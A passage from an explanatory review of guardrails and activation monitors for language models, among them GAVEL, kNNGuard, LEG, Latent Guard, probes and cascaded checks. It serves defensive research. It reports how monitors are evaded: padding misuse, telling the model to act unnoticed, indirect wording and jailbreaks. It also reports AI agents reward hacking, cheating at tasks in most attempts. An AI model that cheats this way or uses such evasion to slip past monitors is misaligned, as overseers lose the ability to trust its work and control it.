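The classifier wrongly flagged fewer ordinary chats than GAVEL did. GAVEL flagged 8.8 per cent of conversations from the UltraChat dataset and 0.8 per cent from DialogueSum, while the classifier flagged 3 per cent from UltraChat and none from DialogueSum. UltraChat includes many requests for written content, so rules that begin with "create content" may cause much of the difference. Few services could tolerate GAVEL's error rate on UltraChat, which would mean wrongly stopping about one chat in eleven.

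GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse tests, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect its style. The scores also vary with the set-up. The e-commerce rule's false alarm rate is 0 per cent in the main results, 4 per cent in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14 per cent in the comparison with MLP neurons.

GPT-4, now an old model, detected plain misuse about as well as GAVEL when it judged the conversations. But when the researchers padded the misuse with unrelated harmless text, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 15 per cent for election propaganda and to zero for tax scams, while GAVEL caught at least 86 per cent in every category. GAVEL keeps track of elements that appeared earlier in a conversation, so padding cannot erase them, but this should also produce more false alarms in long harmless conversations. When the researchers instead told the model to reach its goal without being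 noticed, GAVEL caught 71 per cent of tax scams, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4.

### What other deployers can reuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues call the rules and example texts model-agnostic and used the same ones on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. In conference slides also titled *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) imagine communities and governments publishing rule sets that deployers could copy and edit.

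The trained detector doesn't transfer between models, though, so each deployer has to run the texts through its own model and train a new detector. An identically worded rule could therefore behave differently on each model, because what counts as "personal information" depends on what the local detector has learned.

A deployer can rewrite a rule without any training if the new version uses only existing elements. Adding an element requires new texts and retraining the detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues provide a tool that uses language models to write the elements, rules and texts from a description of the policy. On three outside datasets, rules made this way caught 76 per cent of phishing requests and 91 to 98 per cent of political and hateful content. These are only detection rates, and a rule that is too broad can also score well on them.

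### kNNGuard and the nearest examples

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) requires even less from the deployer, who supplies 50 allowed prompts and 50 forbidden ones. The guardrail runs these once through an unmodified language model and stores the last token's activations at nine evenly spaced layers.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. At each layer, kNNGuard rescales every coordinate by its mean and standard deviation over the 100 stored prompts. It then measures the cosine distance between the new prompt's vector q and each stored vector z:

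d = 1 − (q·z)/(|q| |z|)

The distance d is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Each of the 13 nearest examples gets a weight of 1/d, and the layer's score is the forbidden examples' share of the total weight.

Take the question of how to open a locked car without the key, with three neighbours instead of 13 and invented distances:

| Stored example | Label | Distance | Vote |
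|---|---|---|---|
| How do I hot-wire a car? | Forbidden | 0.20 | 5 |
| I'm locked out of my house, what now? | Allowed | 0.25 | 4 |
| How do I pick a padlock unnoticed? | Forbidden | 0.50 | 2 |

The score is 7/11, or 0.64, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question.

The deployer doesn't have to pick a single best layer. For each layer, kNNGuard computes

J = (squared distance between the two groups' means) / (spread within the groups)

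and gives the layer a weight proportional to eᴶ. If two layers have J values of 1.2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Should the second layer give our question a score of only 0.30, the combined score is 0.73 × 0.64 + 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.55, which is still a flag.

The full system repeats the vote with vectors from a small, separate text-embedding model. If one of the two scores is clearly further from 0.5, kNNGuard uses that score, and otherwise it blends them.

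### Can a reviewer learn from the neighbours?

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) promotes the method mainly for its speed and adaptability, but the stored prompts can also serve as an explanation. A reviewer who sees the three examples above can tell that the guardrail treated the question as one about car theft and decide whether that is fair.

The deployer can then correct it. Suppose the deployer replaces an unrelated allowed prompt with "My keys are locked in my car", which is at distance 0.1 from the question. The new example gets a vote of 10 and displaces the padlock example from the three nearest. The score falls to 5/19, or 0.26, and the question passes. The replacement also slightly changes the means and standard deviations, so every other distance changes too.

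With the real settings, each of the nine layers has its own list of 13 neighbours. One can combine the lists by multiplying each example's share of the vote at a layer by that layer's weight and summing over the layers. The totals for the forbidden examples add up exactly to the activation score. The combined explanation has at most 100 lines, all in plain language.

However, the nearest examples may not be close to the input. When Ronchetti used kNNGuard to detect answers that a source text didn't support, the average distance to the 13 neighbours was about 0.7 even for short inputs. A neighbour at distance 0.65 has a vote of 1.54, and one at 0.75 has a vote of 1.33. The verdict is therefore close to an unweighted count of the neighbours, and the nearest example explains little more of it than the thirteenth.

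The neighbours may also be about different topics from the prompt. kNNGuard usually puts an instruction before each prompt, asking the model to classify it. Two prompts on unrelated topics could then have similar activations because the model is about to give them the same label. The nearest neighbours of a question about cars might be about drugs and fraud, which a reviewer would find hard to use as an explanation.

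### Accuracy, speed and long prompts

Mindgard, an AI-security company, developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University and reports that it averages an F1 of 87.4 across six domains and takes about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The best comparable guard model, which NVIDIA fine-tuned to keep assistants on topic, scored 82.7 and took 126 milliseconds.

kNNGuard's average of 87.4 combines very different scores across domains. It scored 99.1 and 99.3 on two coding tasks and 95.3 on medical prompts, so the other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) must average only about 77. NVIDIA's guard model for safety scored 79.2 on the domains relevant to it, though it took almost ten times as long as kNNGuard. The evidence that kNNGuard can keep an assistant on its subject is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can detect harm.

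Mindgard compares the 7.95 seconds kNNGuard needs to store 100 examples with nearly seven hours of fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use the 6.89 minutes kNNGuard took to store 13,854 prompts, which is still about 60 times faster than fine-tuning. But a linear probe would be almost as quick to set up, because both methods need one pass of the examples through the language model, and fitting a probe to 100 stored vectors takes only a moment.

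Ronchetti tested kNNGuard independently on Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, using the content-moderation dataset Aegis 2.0. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, its AUC was 0.75 on Gemma and 0.81 on Qwen. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the AUC of the activation score alone fell to 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than chance. A prompt's length shifts the last token's activations, so a long prompt ends up far from all the short examples, harmful or not.

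Adding a second set of long examples raised the whole system's average AUC on long prompts from 0.72 to 0.89, so a deployer can improve the system substantially just by choosing better examples. However, the text-embedding vote also reached 0.89 by itself, so the language model's activations added nothing to an ordinary comparison of texts on this test.

Similar methods replace the examples with a summary of them. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* measures how closely a prompt's activations resemble safe and unsafe patterns. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) treats a breach of a company's own policy as an unusual pattern of activations. These summaries may work well for detection, but they give the reviewer a distance rather than an example to read.

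### LEG marks the words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a separate text classifier with 22 to 304 million parameters. It doesn't use the served model's activations. One output labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and another marks the words that justify the label.

Few datasets mark which words make a prompt unsafe, so Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to label them. They asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, and had it list the relevant words each time. If it rejected the incorrect description and accepted the correct one, they kept the words that appeared in both lists. Otherwise they trained on the prompt without word labels. People who checked a sample largely agreed with the words chosen.

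The largest LEG, trained on WildGuardMix, has a test F1 of 87.7, close to the 88.0 of the linear probe on Gemma 3 27B. Llama Guard 3 8B has almost the same score in both papers, so the figures seem comparable. LEG's text model without word labels scored 87.1, which suggests the explanations do not reduce accuracy.

Marked words are probably the quickest of these explanations to check. If LEG flags "How to kill a computer process?" and marks "kill", the reviewer sees the mistake at once. But the classifier doesn't use the marks to reach its verdict. The verdict and the marks are separate outputs that share only the underlying network. Islam and Surdeanu report a test that supports the marks' faithfulness. A reviewer can also test a single case by deleting the marked words and running LEG again.

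### Correcting a false alarm

Suppose each guardrail wrongly flags a charity's fundraising email as phishing.

| Guardrail | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can check | How the deployer can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | A rule, its elements and the words where they appeared | Whether the email contains those elements | Edit the rule |
| kNNGuard | The nearest stored prompts and their labels | Whether they resemble the email | Add or swap an example |
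| LEG | Marked words | Whether the verdict changes without them | Relabel prompts and retrain |
| Linear probe | A score and numbered coordinates | Whether the contributions add up | Add labelled emails and retrain |

GAVEL's fix has the most predictable side effects. If the deployer requires "click" together with "personal information", the email passes, but anyone reading the new rule can see that a phishing message containing only a link will pass too. The side effects of a new kNNGuard example depend on its distance from future prompts, so the deployer has to find them by testing. Retraining a probe can change the verdict on any prompt, but it takes little time and a validation set will catch the worst effects, so a deployer with good validation data may not gain much from avoiding retraining.

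No user study seems to have tested whether any of these explanations helps reviewers tell correct flags from false alarms. The human check of LEG's word labels comes closest, but it evaluated the training data rather than reviewers' decisions.

The readable part of each explanation also depends on something unexplained. kNNGuard doesn't explain why two prompts are close. Its cosine distance can be split exactly into one product per residual coordinate, but those coordinates are identified only by number, like those in the Gemma bomb example. GAVEL's "personal information" label is the output of a neural network that takes roughly 57,000 numbers per token as input on Mistral 7B. A reviewer can inspect the 300 texts that defined the element, but not how the network got from those texts to its label for this email.

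One of GAVEL's results suggests that the names of its detectors can mislead. The rule for election propaganda is "create content" AND "electoral politics", which taken literally covers a neutral article about a voting system. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions behind their rules, it flagged 30 per cent of the harmless election conversations. It flagged none without the definitions, and GAVEL flagged 1 per cent. If GPT-4 applied the rule as written, GAVEL's detectors must respond to something narrower than their names suggest. This makes GAVEL more accurate, but the rule a reviewer reads is then not quite the rule GAVEL applies.

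## Do these monitors catch more than the model's own refusals?

Chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a guardrail is useful mainly for the ones the model would otherwise answer. Most safety benchmarks, however, count every harmful request the same. A guardrail that only detects the model's own inclination to refuse can therefore do very well on a benchmark and still miss the harmful requests that the model would answer.

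### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

The main evidence that models hold a separate signal of harm comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the residual streams of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the few fixed tokens that the chat template then adds to close the user's turn and open the model's reply.

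Zhao and colleagues noticed that the models refused less when the closing template tokens were missing. Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms in the template. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this experiment in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that most of the replies had become incoherent. A search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" counts an incoherent reply as acceptance.

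Zhao and colleagues found better evidence in the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for answered harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template seem to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

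To test this causally, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second, each as the difference between two group averages. They then followed a harmless request with a question, telling the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", so the two directions evidently have different effects. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers applied the refusal direction to every token, including those just before the reply, and the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question.

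### Latent Guard

Latent Guard turns the harmfulness signal into a classifier. It takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and averages each group's activations at the end of the instruction, layer by layer. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the two averages and h for a new request's activations, the score is

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

Latent Guard flags the request if the score is above zero. For example, if a model had two layers, with cosines of 0.62 and 0.55 at the first and 0.48 and 0.50 at the second, the score would be (0.07 − 0.02)/2 = 0.025, so Latent Guard would flag the request.

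Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on harmful requests that the models had answered. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75 per cent of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, and Llama Guard caught 18 per cent. But for jailbreaks that used a fixed template, Latent Guard caught 54 per cent and Llama Guard 91 per cent. Results for plain harmful requests were also mixed. Latent Guard caught 94 per cent on Llama 2, compared with 46 per cent for Llama Guard, but 55 per cent on Qwen2, compared with 59 per cent.

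These figures don't show how often Latent Guard flags harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues did test it on harmless requests that the models had refused, and it let 79 to 100 per cent of them through. The results were less encouraging on ToxicChat, where the Llama 2 version caught 73 per cent of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 65 per cent of the safe ones. Llama Guard caught 47 per cent of the unsafe prompts and flagged 7 per cent of the safe ones. The other two versions of Latent Guard caught fewer unsafe prompts than Llama Guard and flagged more safe ones.

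Zhao and colleagues blame the small, narrow set of examples. Adding about 50 harmful examples from the test domain greatly increased detection on OpenAI-Moderation. But they reported the effect only for harmful texts, so false alarms may also have increased.

### High scores on standard benchmarks

Two other projects report strong results for activation monitors. *Safety Beyond the Interface* applies its six-layer network to the last token's activations at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the BeaverTails score above, it reports F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. The guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 81.9 and 77.3 on Aegis 2.0, in results taken from an earlier paper.

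The 99.1 comes only from WildJailbreak's plain prompts, not its jailbreaks. Saglam and colleagues found these prompts easy to separate, and chat models also tend to refuse plainly harmful requests. The paper doesn't compare the probe with the model's refusals, so most of the harmful requests the probe caught could be ones the model would have refused anyway.

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) used a simpler detector on more varied data. They tested four text-generating models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, such as BERT, which turn text into vectors but do not write replies. At each layer, they found the direction that best separated 250 safe prompts from 250 unsafe ones, relative to the spread within each group. They chose the layer where this direction worked best on another 100 prompts and trained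 a linear classifier at that layer, with a separate classifier for each domain and language.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged over two kinds of linear classifier for Llama and BERT.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, linear | BERT, linear | Granite Guardian 5B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99.0 | 95.5 | 87.5 | 58.9 |
| Law | 97.9 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 35.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 95.7 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 81.6 |
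| Social media messaging | 79.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 62.1 |
| Prompt injection | 87.4 | 80.8 | 41.7 | 59.1 |
| ToxiGen (subtle hate speech) | 74.4 | 68.8 | 19.2 | 54.0 |

Logistic regression on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on only 200 prompts per language, scored from 75.0 in Arabic to 83.5 in German across 16 languages other than English. By comparison, a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 66.7 if half the prompts were unsafe. Ermellino and colleagues did not test guard models in these languages because several of the models had little training in them.

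A few hundred examples are evidently enough to build a useful detector for a particular policy. The guard models had not seen those policies, which explains much of the gap, as in the earlier comparisons on WildGuardMix. BERT has no chat training and never refuses, yet a linear classifier on its activations reached 95.5 in finance. Much of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts must therefore be visible in the text, which weakens the idea that the classifier depends on a chat model's internal assessment of the prompt.

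Ermellino and colleagues also claim that their direction causally influences the model's decisions. They test this by subtracting the direction from an unsafe prompt's activations and rerunning the probe, which then labels the prompt safe. Any linear probe would do the same, because subtracting α times the unit vector w/|w| lowers the logit by α|w|, and a large enough α always reverses a flag. The researchers never put the altered activations back into the language model, so the test can't show what the model would have done.

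### Recall on requests the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often the model itself answers harmful requests, which these benchmark scores leave out. He prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each request the same. Gemma 4 31B wrote eight replies to each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

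For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered an indirect one. Karne had two independent graders judge those answers against the original request, and both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of them, so the indirect versions were not simply milder requests.

He then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary chats. For the indirect versions, recall was as follows:

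| Monitor | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |

The linear probe looks slightly better than WildGuard on the requests that the model refused, but it catches less than half as many as WildGuard does among the requests that the model answered. A benchmark made up mostly of refused requests can therefore rank monitors in the wrong order.

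The results also suggest that a model often does not recognise harm in the requests it answers. Karne measured Gemma 4's harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary chats. The signal averaged 3.1 to 4.9 for refused requests, depending on the wording, but only 1.2 to 1.5 for answered ones. The answered requests did produce some signal, but it was usually too weak to pass the Latent Guard threshold of 2.1.

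Karne argues that both models and monitors fail because they treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. He tested this in Qwen3Guard by computing the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect requests, then adding that difference to its activations without changing the text. The guard then flagged every indirect request that Gemma had answered, up from 26 per cent. The same difference computed from harmless requests had nearly as much effect, which is good evidence that wording alone can change whether the guard flags a request.

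Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness raised its recall on answered requests from 24 to 89 per cent. Better training data might also help activation probes, but their performance would still depend on how much evidence of harm the model's activations contain.

### How a detector can look better by flagging more

Karne used the same false alarm rate for all the monitors but did not treat the model's refusals as a detector. Refusals can be scored like any other flag, but they have no adjustable threshold, so they have only one recall and one false alarm rate.

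Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| Detector | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32 | 5 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.3 | 60 | 30 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.5 | 42 | 15 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.7 | 24 | 5 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor catches almost twice as many harmful requests as the model refuses, but it also flags six times as many harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flags five harmless requests, the same number that the model refuses, and catches eight fewer harmful requests than the model does.

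Suppose the monitor flags 18 of the 32 harmful requests that the model refused and 6 of the 68 that it answered. The difference of eight comes from missing 14 requests that the model refused and catching 6 that it answered. An operator who uses the monitor alongside the model's refusals still benefits from those 6, but gets up to five extra false alarms.

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on Gemma 3 27B, using harmful and harmless requests disguised with the same kinds of jailbreak. At its published threshold, Latent Guard flagged 84 per cent of the harmful requests and 74 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 57 per cent of the harmful requests and 7 per cent of the harmless ones. Judged only on harmful requests, Latent Guard would look like the better detector, although Llama Guard 3 was much better at telling the two kinds apart.

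### Fifteen models and 38 monitors

Mishra and colleagues tested 15 instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, and one Gemma 4 model. They built 38 monitors by combining several kinds of classifier with different training sets and the two token positions. The classifiers included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions meant to detect refusal. The largest training set had 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

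For comparison, they trained ordinary text classifiers on the same examples. One used counts of words and word pairs, and others used vectors from a small text-embedding model. They also tested Llama Guard 3 8B without further training.

On familiar data, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998, and even the word-counting classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 reworded requests for the main test. The 1,712 harmful requests used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrapping. The 536 harmless ones either had jailbreak wrapping or contained an alarming word. In one, the user wanted four synonyms to "murder" in an essay.

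They labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They then set each monitor's threshold for each model so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The median model refused 4.5 per cent of the harmless requests (about 24) and 32.1 per cent of the harmful ones.

### What makes a monitor faithful

Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score as a mixture:

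score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment depends on what the request asks for, and the plan is the model's inclination to refuse it. A monitor is called faithful if its score depends mostly on the judgment. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate because the judgment can be wrong, while an unfaithful one can be accurate but will tend to fail when the model does.

Harm and refusal usually occur together, so accuracy alone can't show which of them a monitor follows. The main test uses requests on which two models disagree. Suppose Gemma and Qwen each have a monitor, and both monitors give the same score to any text. If requests that Gemma refused outscore those it answered 70 per cent of the time, then requests that Qwen refused outscore those it answered only 30 per cent of the time, because the two groups have swapped places. The test adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

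0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0

If each monitor instead followed its own model 70 per cent of the time, the result would be 0.4. For comparison, scoring the reworded requests by the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal gives 0.49.

Latent Guard scored 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 at the end of the template. This supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions in a much larger set of models. But in six models, including Gemma 3 27B, Latent Guard's score at the end of the instruction still followed the model's own mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. The test also can't detect an inclination to refuse that all the models share.

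### Results at the same false alarm rate

The linear probes and the embedding classifier were trained on the largest training set, and Latent Guard on its original 200 examples. The first column is the median share of harmful requests caught. The gain is the median of the per-model differences, so it may not equal the difference between the medians. The last column is the number of models for which the monitor's result clearly differed from that of the model's own refusals.

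| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Gain over refusal, points | Models better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% | −10.2 | 0 / 13 |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 43.9% | +7.4 | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% | −2.0 | 1 / 1 |
| Linear probe, end of template | 30.1% | −2.5 | 1 / 7 |
| Embedding classifier (logistic regression) | 32.7% | −0.4 | 2 / 1 |
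| Llama Guard 3 8B | 39.5% | +6.8 | 9 / 2 |

Latent Guard as published catches fewer harmful requests than the refusals it was meant to supplement. The linear probe at the same token and a text classifier with no access to the model each catch about as many as the refusals do. Llama Guard 3 catches more than either in most models. On Gemma 3 27B, refusals caught 32.1 per cent of the harmful requests, while Latent Guard caught 22.5 per cent when applied at the end of the instruction and 48.4 per cent at the end of the template.

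Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain at the end of the template to measuring the model's inclination to refuse more finely than a yes-or-no label does. Directions built to detect refusal caught about as much there as Latent Guard did. Training the linear probe on more examples of harm also made it worse at this position, from a gain of 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to a loss of 2.5 with 2,000. More examples should have helped if the probe had been detecting a judgment of harm. Across all 38 monitors, only those that tracked the model's own decisions clearly beat its refusals.

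The phrase list accounts for part of the gain. An outside language model checked 135 replies to harmful requests that the list had counted as answers, and only 13 of them gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. Latent Guard can therefore look better than the model's refusals just by flagging a request that the model did refuse. Mishra and colleagues read the opening lines of twelve replies to requests that Latent Guard had flagged at the end of the template and the list had counted as answered. Three or four complied outright, so the monitor does catch some harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

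A better detector is clearly possible on this test. Jev, a commercial classifier that reads the request and a written definition of harm, caught 66.8 per cent at the same false alarm rate. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not published Jev's size or training data, so the comparison doesn't show what it would take to match that result.

### Where activations still add something

Whether the monitors catch more than refusals overall depends on the mix of requests. Refusals caught only 4.7 per cent of persuasive requests, while some monitors at the end of the instruction caught up to 26 per cent. On slang and other surface changes, refusals caught 64.8 per cent and most monitors caught less. The linear probe at the end of the instruction also has one clear advantage over text classifiers, on persuasive requests. With 2,000 examples per class, its AUC on these requests was 0.11 higher than that of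 the embedding classifier using the same kind of regression, and it was higher in all 15 models. An operator who mostly sees persuasive requests could therefore benefit more from a probe.

Probes with enough training also did better than refusals on harmless requests with alarming words. When Mishra and colleagues matched the probe's false alarm rate to that of refusals on those requests alone, the linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests. But at that threshold it flagged 59 per cent of the harmless requests with jailbreak wrapping, compared with 4 per cent for refusals. The probe could suit a service that sees many requests with alarming words and few with jailbreak-style wrapping, but it would be a poor fit for a public chatbot.

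A deployer would normally use a monitor alongside the model's refusals, whereas a matched comparison tests it as a replacement for them. When both are used, it doesn't matter if the monitor misses a request that the model refuses. On Gemma 3 27B, Latent Guard at the end of the template flagged 27 per cent of the harmful requests that the phrase list counted as answered. Together, the monitor and the refusals would stop about 50 per cent of the harmful requests, up from 32 per cent with refusals alone. The false alarm rate would rise from 3.7 per cent to at most 7.4, and probably less, because the monitor tends to flag the same harmless requests that the model mistakenly refuses. Some of the additional harmful requests it stopped would have received harmless replies anyway, so the real benefit is smaller than 18 points.

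Karne's results are more informative for this combined use because he judged the replies themselves and measured recall on the requests that Gemma 4 answered. The linear probe caught about a fifth of the indirect requests in this group at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It added modestly to the model's refusals, while WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard added much more.

Mishra and colleagues tested only two token positions. Their test doesn't cover the TPC, which beat a linear probe on ToxicChat, because the TPC averages the activations of all tokens. It also doesn't cover SAE features or readable MLP neurons. The threshold for a typical model rests on about 24 false alarms, so individual results are imprecise. Neither study tested deliberate attacks, which can evade monitors that work well on ordinary requests.

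Base models and models with their refusals removed need a different comparison. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) covers 12 base, instruction-tuned and altered models, most with about a billion parameters or fewer. It reports a mean AUC of 0.982 for a harm direction fitted to 100 examples per class, and removing the refusal mechanism changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the harmfulness signal barely changed after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

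The case for activation monitors is strongest when a model rarely refuses, because almost every harmful request is then left for the monitor to catch. A deployer whose fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals might be in this position. But the tests on altered models show only that the signal survives the alteration. Mishra and colleagues found near-perfect scores on familiar data and much lower scores after rewording, but they did not test altered models. An ordinary text classifier or guard model would also keep working after such a change, so activation monitors still need to outperform these alternatives.

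## Running a guardrail on a served open-weight model

Few companies can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,400 GB, a hundred times as much as Gemma 3 27B's. Most users therefore pay a host to run the model. They receive only text and, like customers of a closed model, can't access the activations, so only the host, or a company working with it, can offer them an activation monitor.

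Goodfire launched a guardrail service in October 2026 for users of Baseten, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to a press summary, testing it on 1,500 Kimi K3 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for having a cheaper language model check every step. The service caught 94 per cent of bad sessions and flagged 8.7 per cent of safe ones.

These figures don't show what made a session bad. The best clue is Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which appeared a month before the launch and describes probes for Kimi K3 and two other open models. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. So in the bad sessions, an AI agent probably cheated at a legitimate task. If so, the test didn't measure how well the service detects harmful requests from users.

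### How many flags are correct

If 1 per cent of 100,000 sessions are bad, the service catches 940 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flags 8,613 of the 99,000 safe ones. Only about one flag in ten is correct. The same detection and false alarm rates give very different results for other shares:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Flags that are correct |
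|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | 8,691 | 1% |
| 1% | 940 | 8,613 | 10% |
| 10% | 9,400 | 7,830 | 55% |
| 50% | 47,000 | 4,350 | 92% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 10.8 (0.94/0.087). A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 8.5 per cent of all sessions are bad.

In agent sessions similar to those Goodfire tested, reward hacking may well be common enough for a reviewer to trust most flags. Goodfire found cheating in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts across three models and three benchmarks. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. If they made up 1 per cent of it, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 8.7 to about 0.95 per cent for half the flags to be correct, assuming the monitor still caught 94 per cent of harmful requests.

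The 8.7 per cent is also a rate per session, and an agent's session can have many steps. Suppose a monitor flags a session whenever any of its 50 steps scores above a threshold. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent per step would produce a rate of 8.7 per cent per session. A threshold that works for single requests can therefore flag far too many long sessions.

### Adding a slower second check

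An operator can send flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of straight to a person. The TPC's internal cascade is similar, but its later terms use the same activations as the first, whereas a separate model that reads the text can make different mistakes.

Suppose the second check correctly flags 90 per cent of the bad sessions it sees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. These rates are invented. Let each check cost 15.5 cents, the price per session of the step-by-step checker in Goodfire's test, and let 1 per cent of 100,000 sessions be bad:

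| Set-up | Bad sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Flags that are correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation monitor alone | 940 | 8,613 | 10% | $3,400 |
| Second check on every session | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | $15,500 |
| Monitor, then second check | 846 | 431 | 66% | $4,900 |

The combination is far more precise than either check alone and costs less than a third as much as running the second check on everything. But it catches fewer bad sessions, because both checks have to flag a session.

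The example optimistically assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged sessions as on others. A safe session that the monitor wrongly flagged may also look suspicious to a person or a language model. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of these sessions instead of 5, only a third of the final flags would be correct.

A second check also can't catch anything the monitor missed. On the indirect requests that Gemma 4 answered, putting Karne's linear probe in front of gpt-oss-safeguard would cut the detection rate from 55 per cent to at most 21 per cent. An operator should therefore set a lower threshold for the probe than if the probe ran alone. This produces more false alarms at that stage, but the second check can remove many of them.

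OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents this classifier as suitable where good labels with reasons matter more than speed. The classifier reads a written policy along with the text, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. Because its weights are open, a host could run both stages on its own machines.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes

The best-documented example of this design protects a closed model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

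Anthropic tested the system in shadow deployment, running it on real traffic without affecting the replies. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, or 50 exchanges in 100,000, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05 per cent, but most flags could still be wrong. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 10 of the 50 flags would be correct.

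The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through. The evidence on that comes from more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the classifiers Anthropic was evaluating. No one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that consistently extracted detailed answers to all the target questions. The system with the probe was the hardest to break of those tested.

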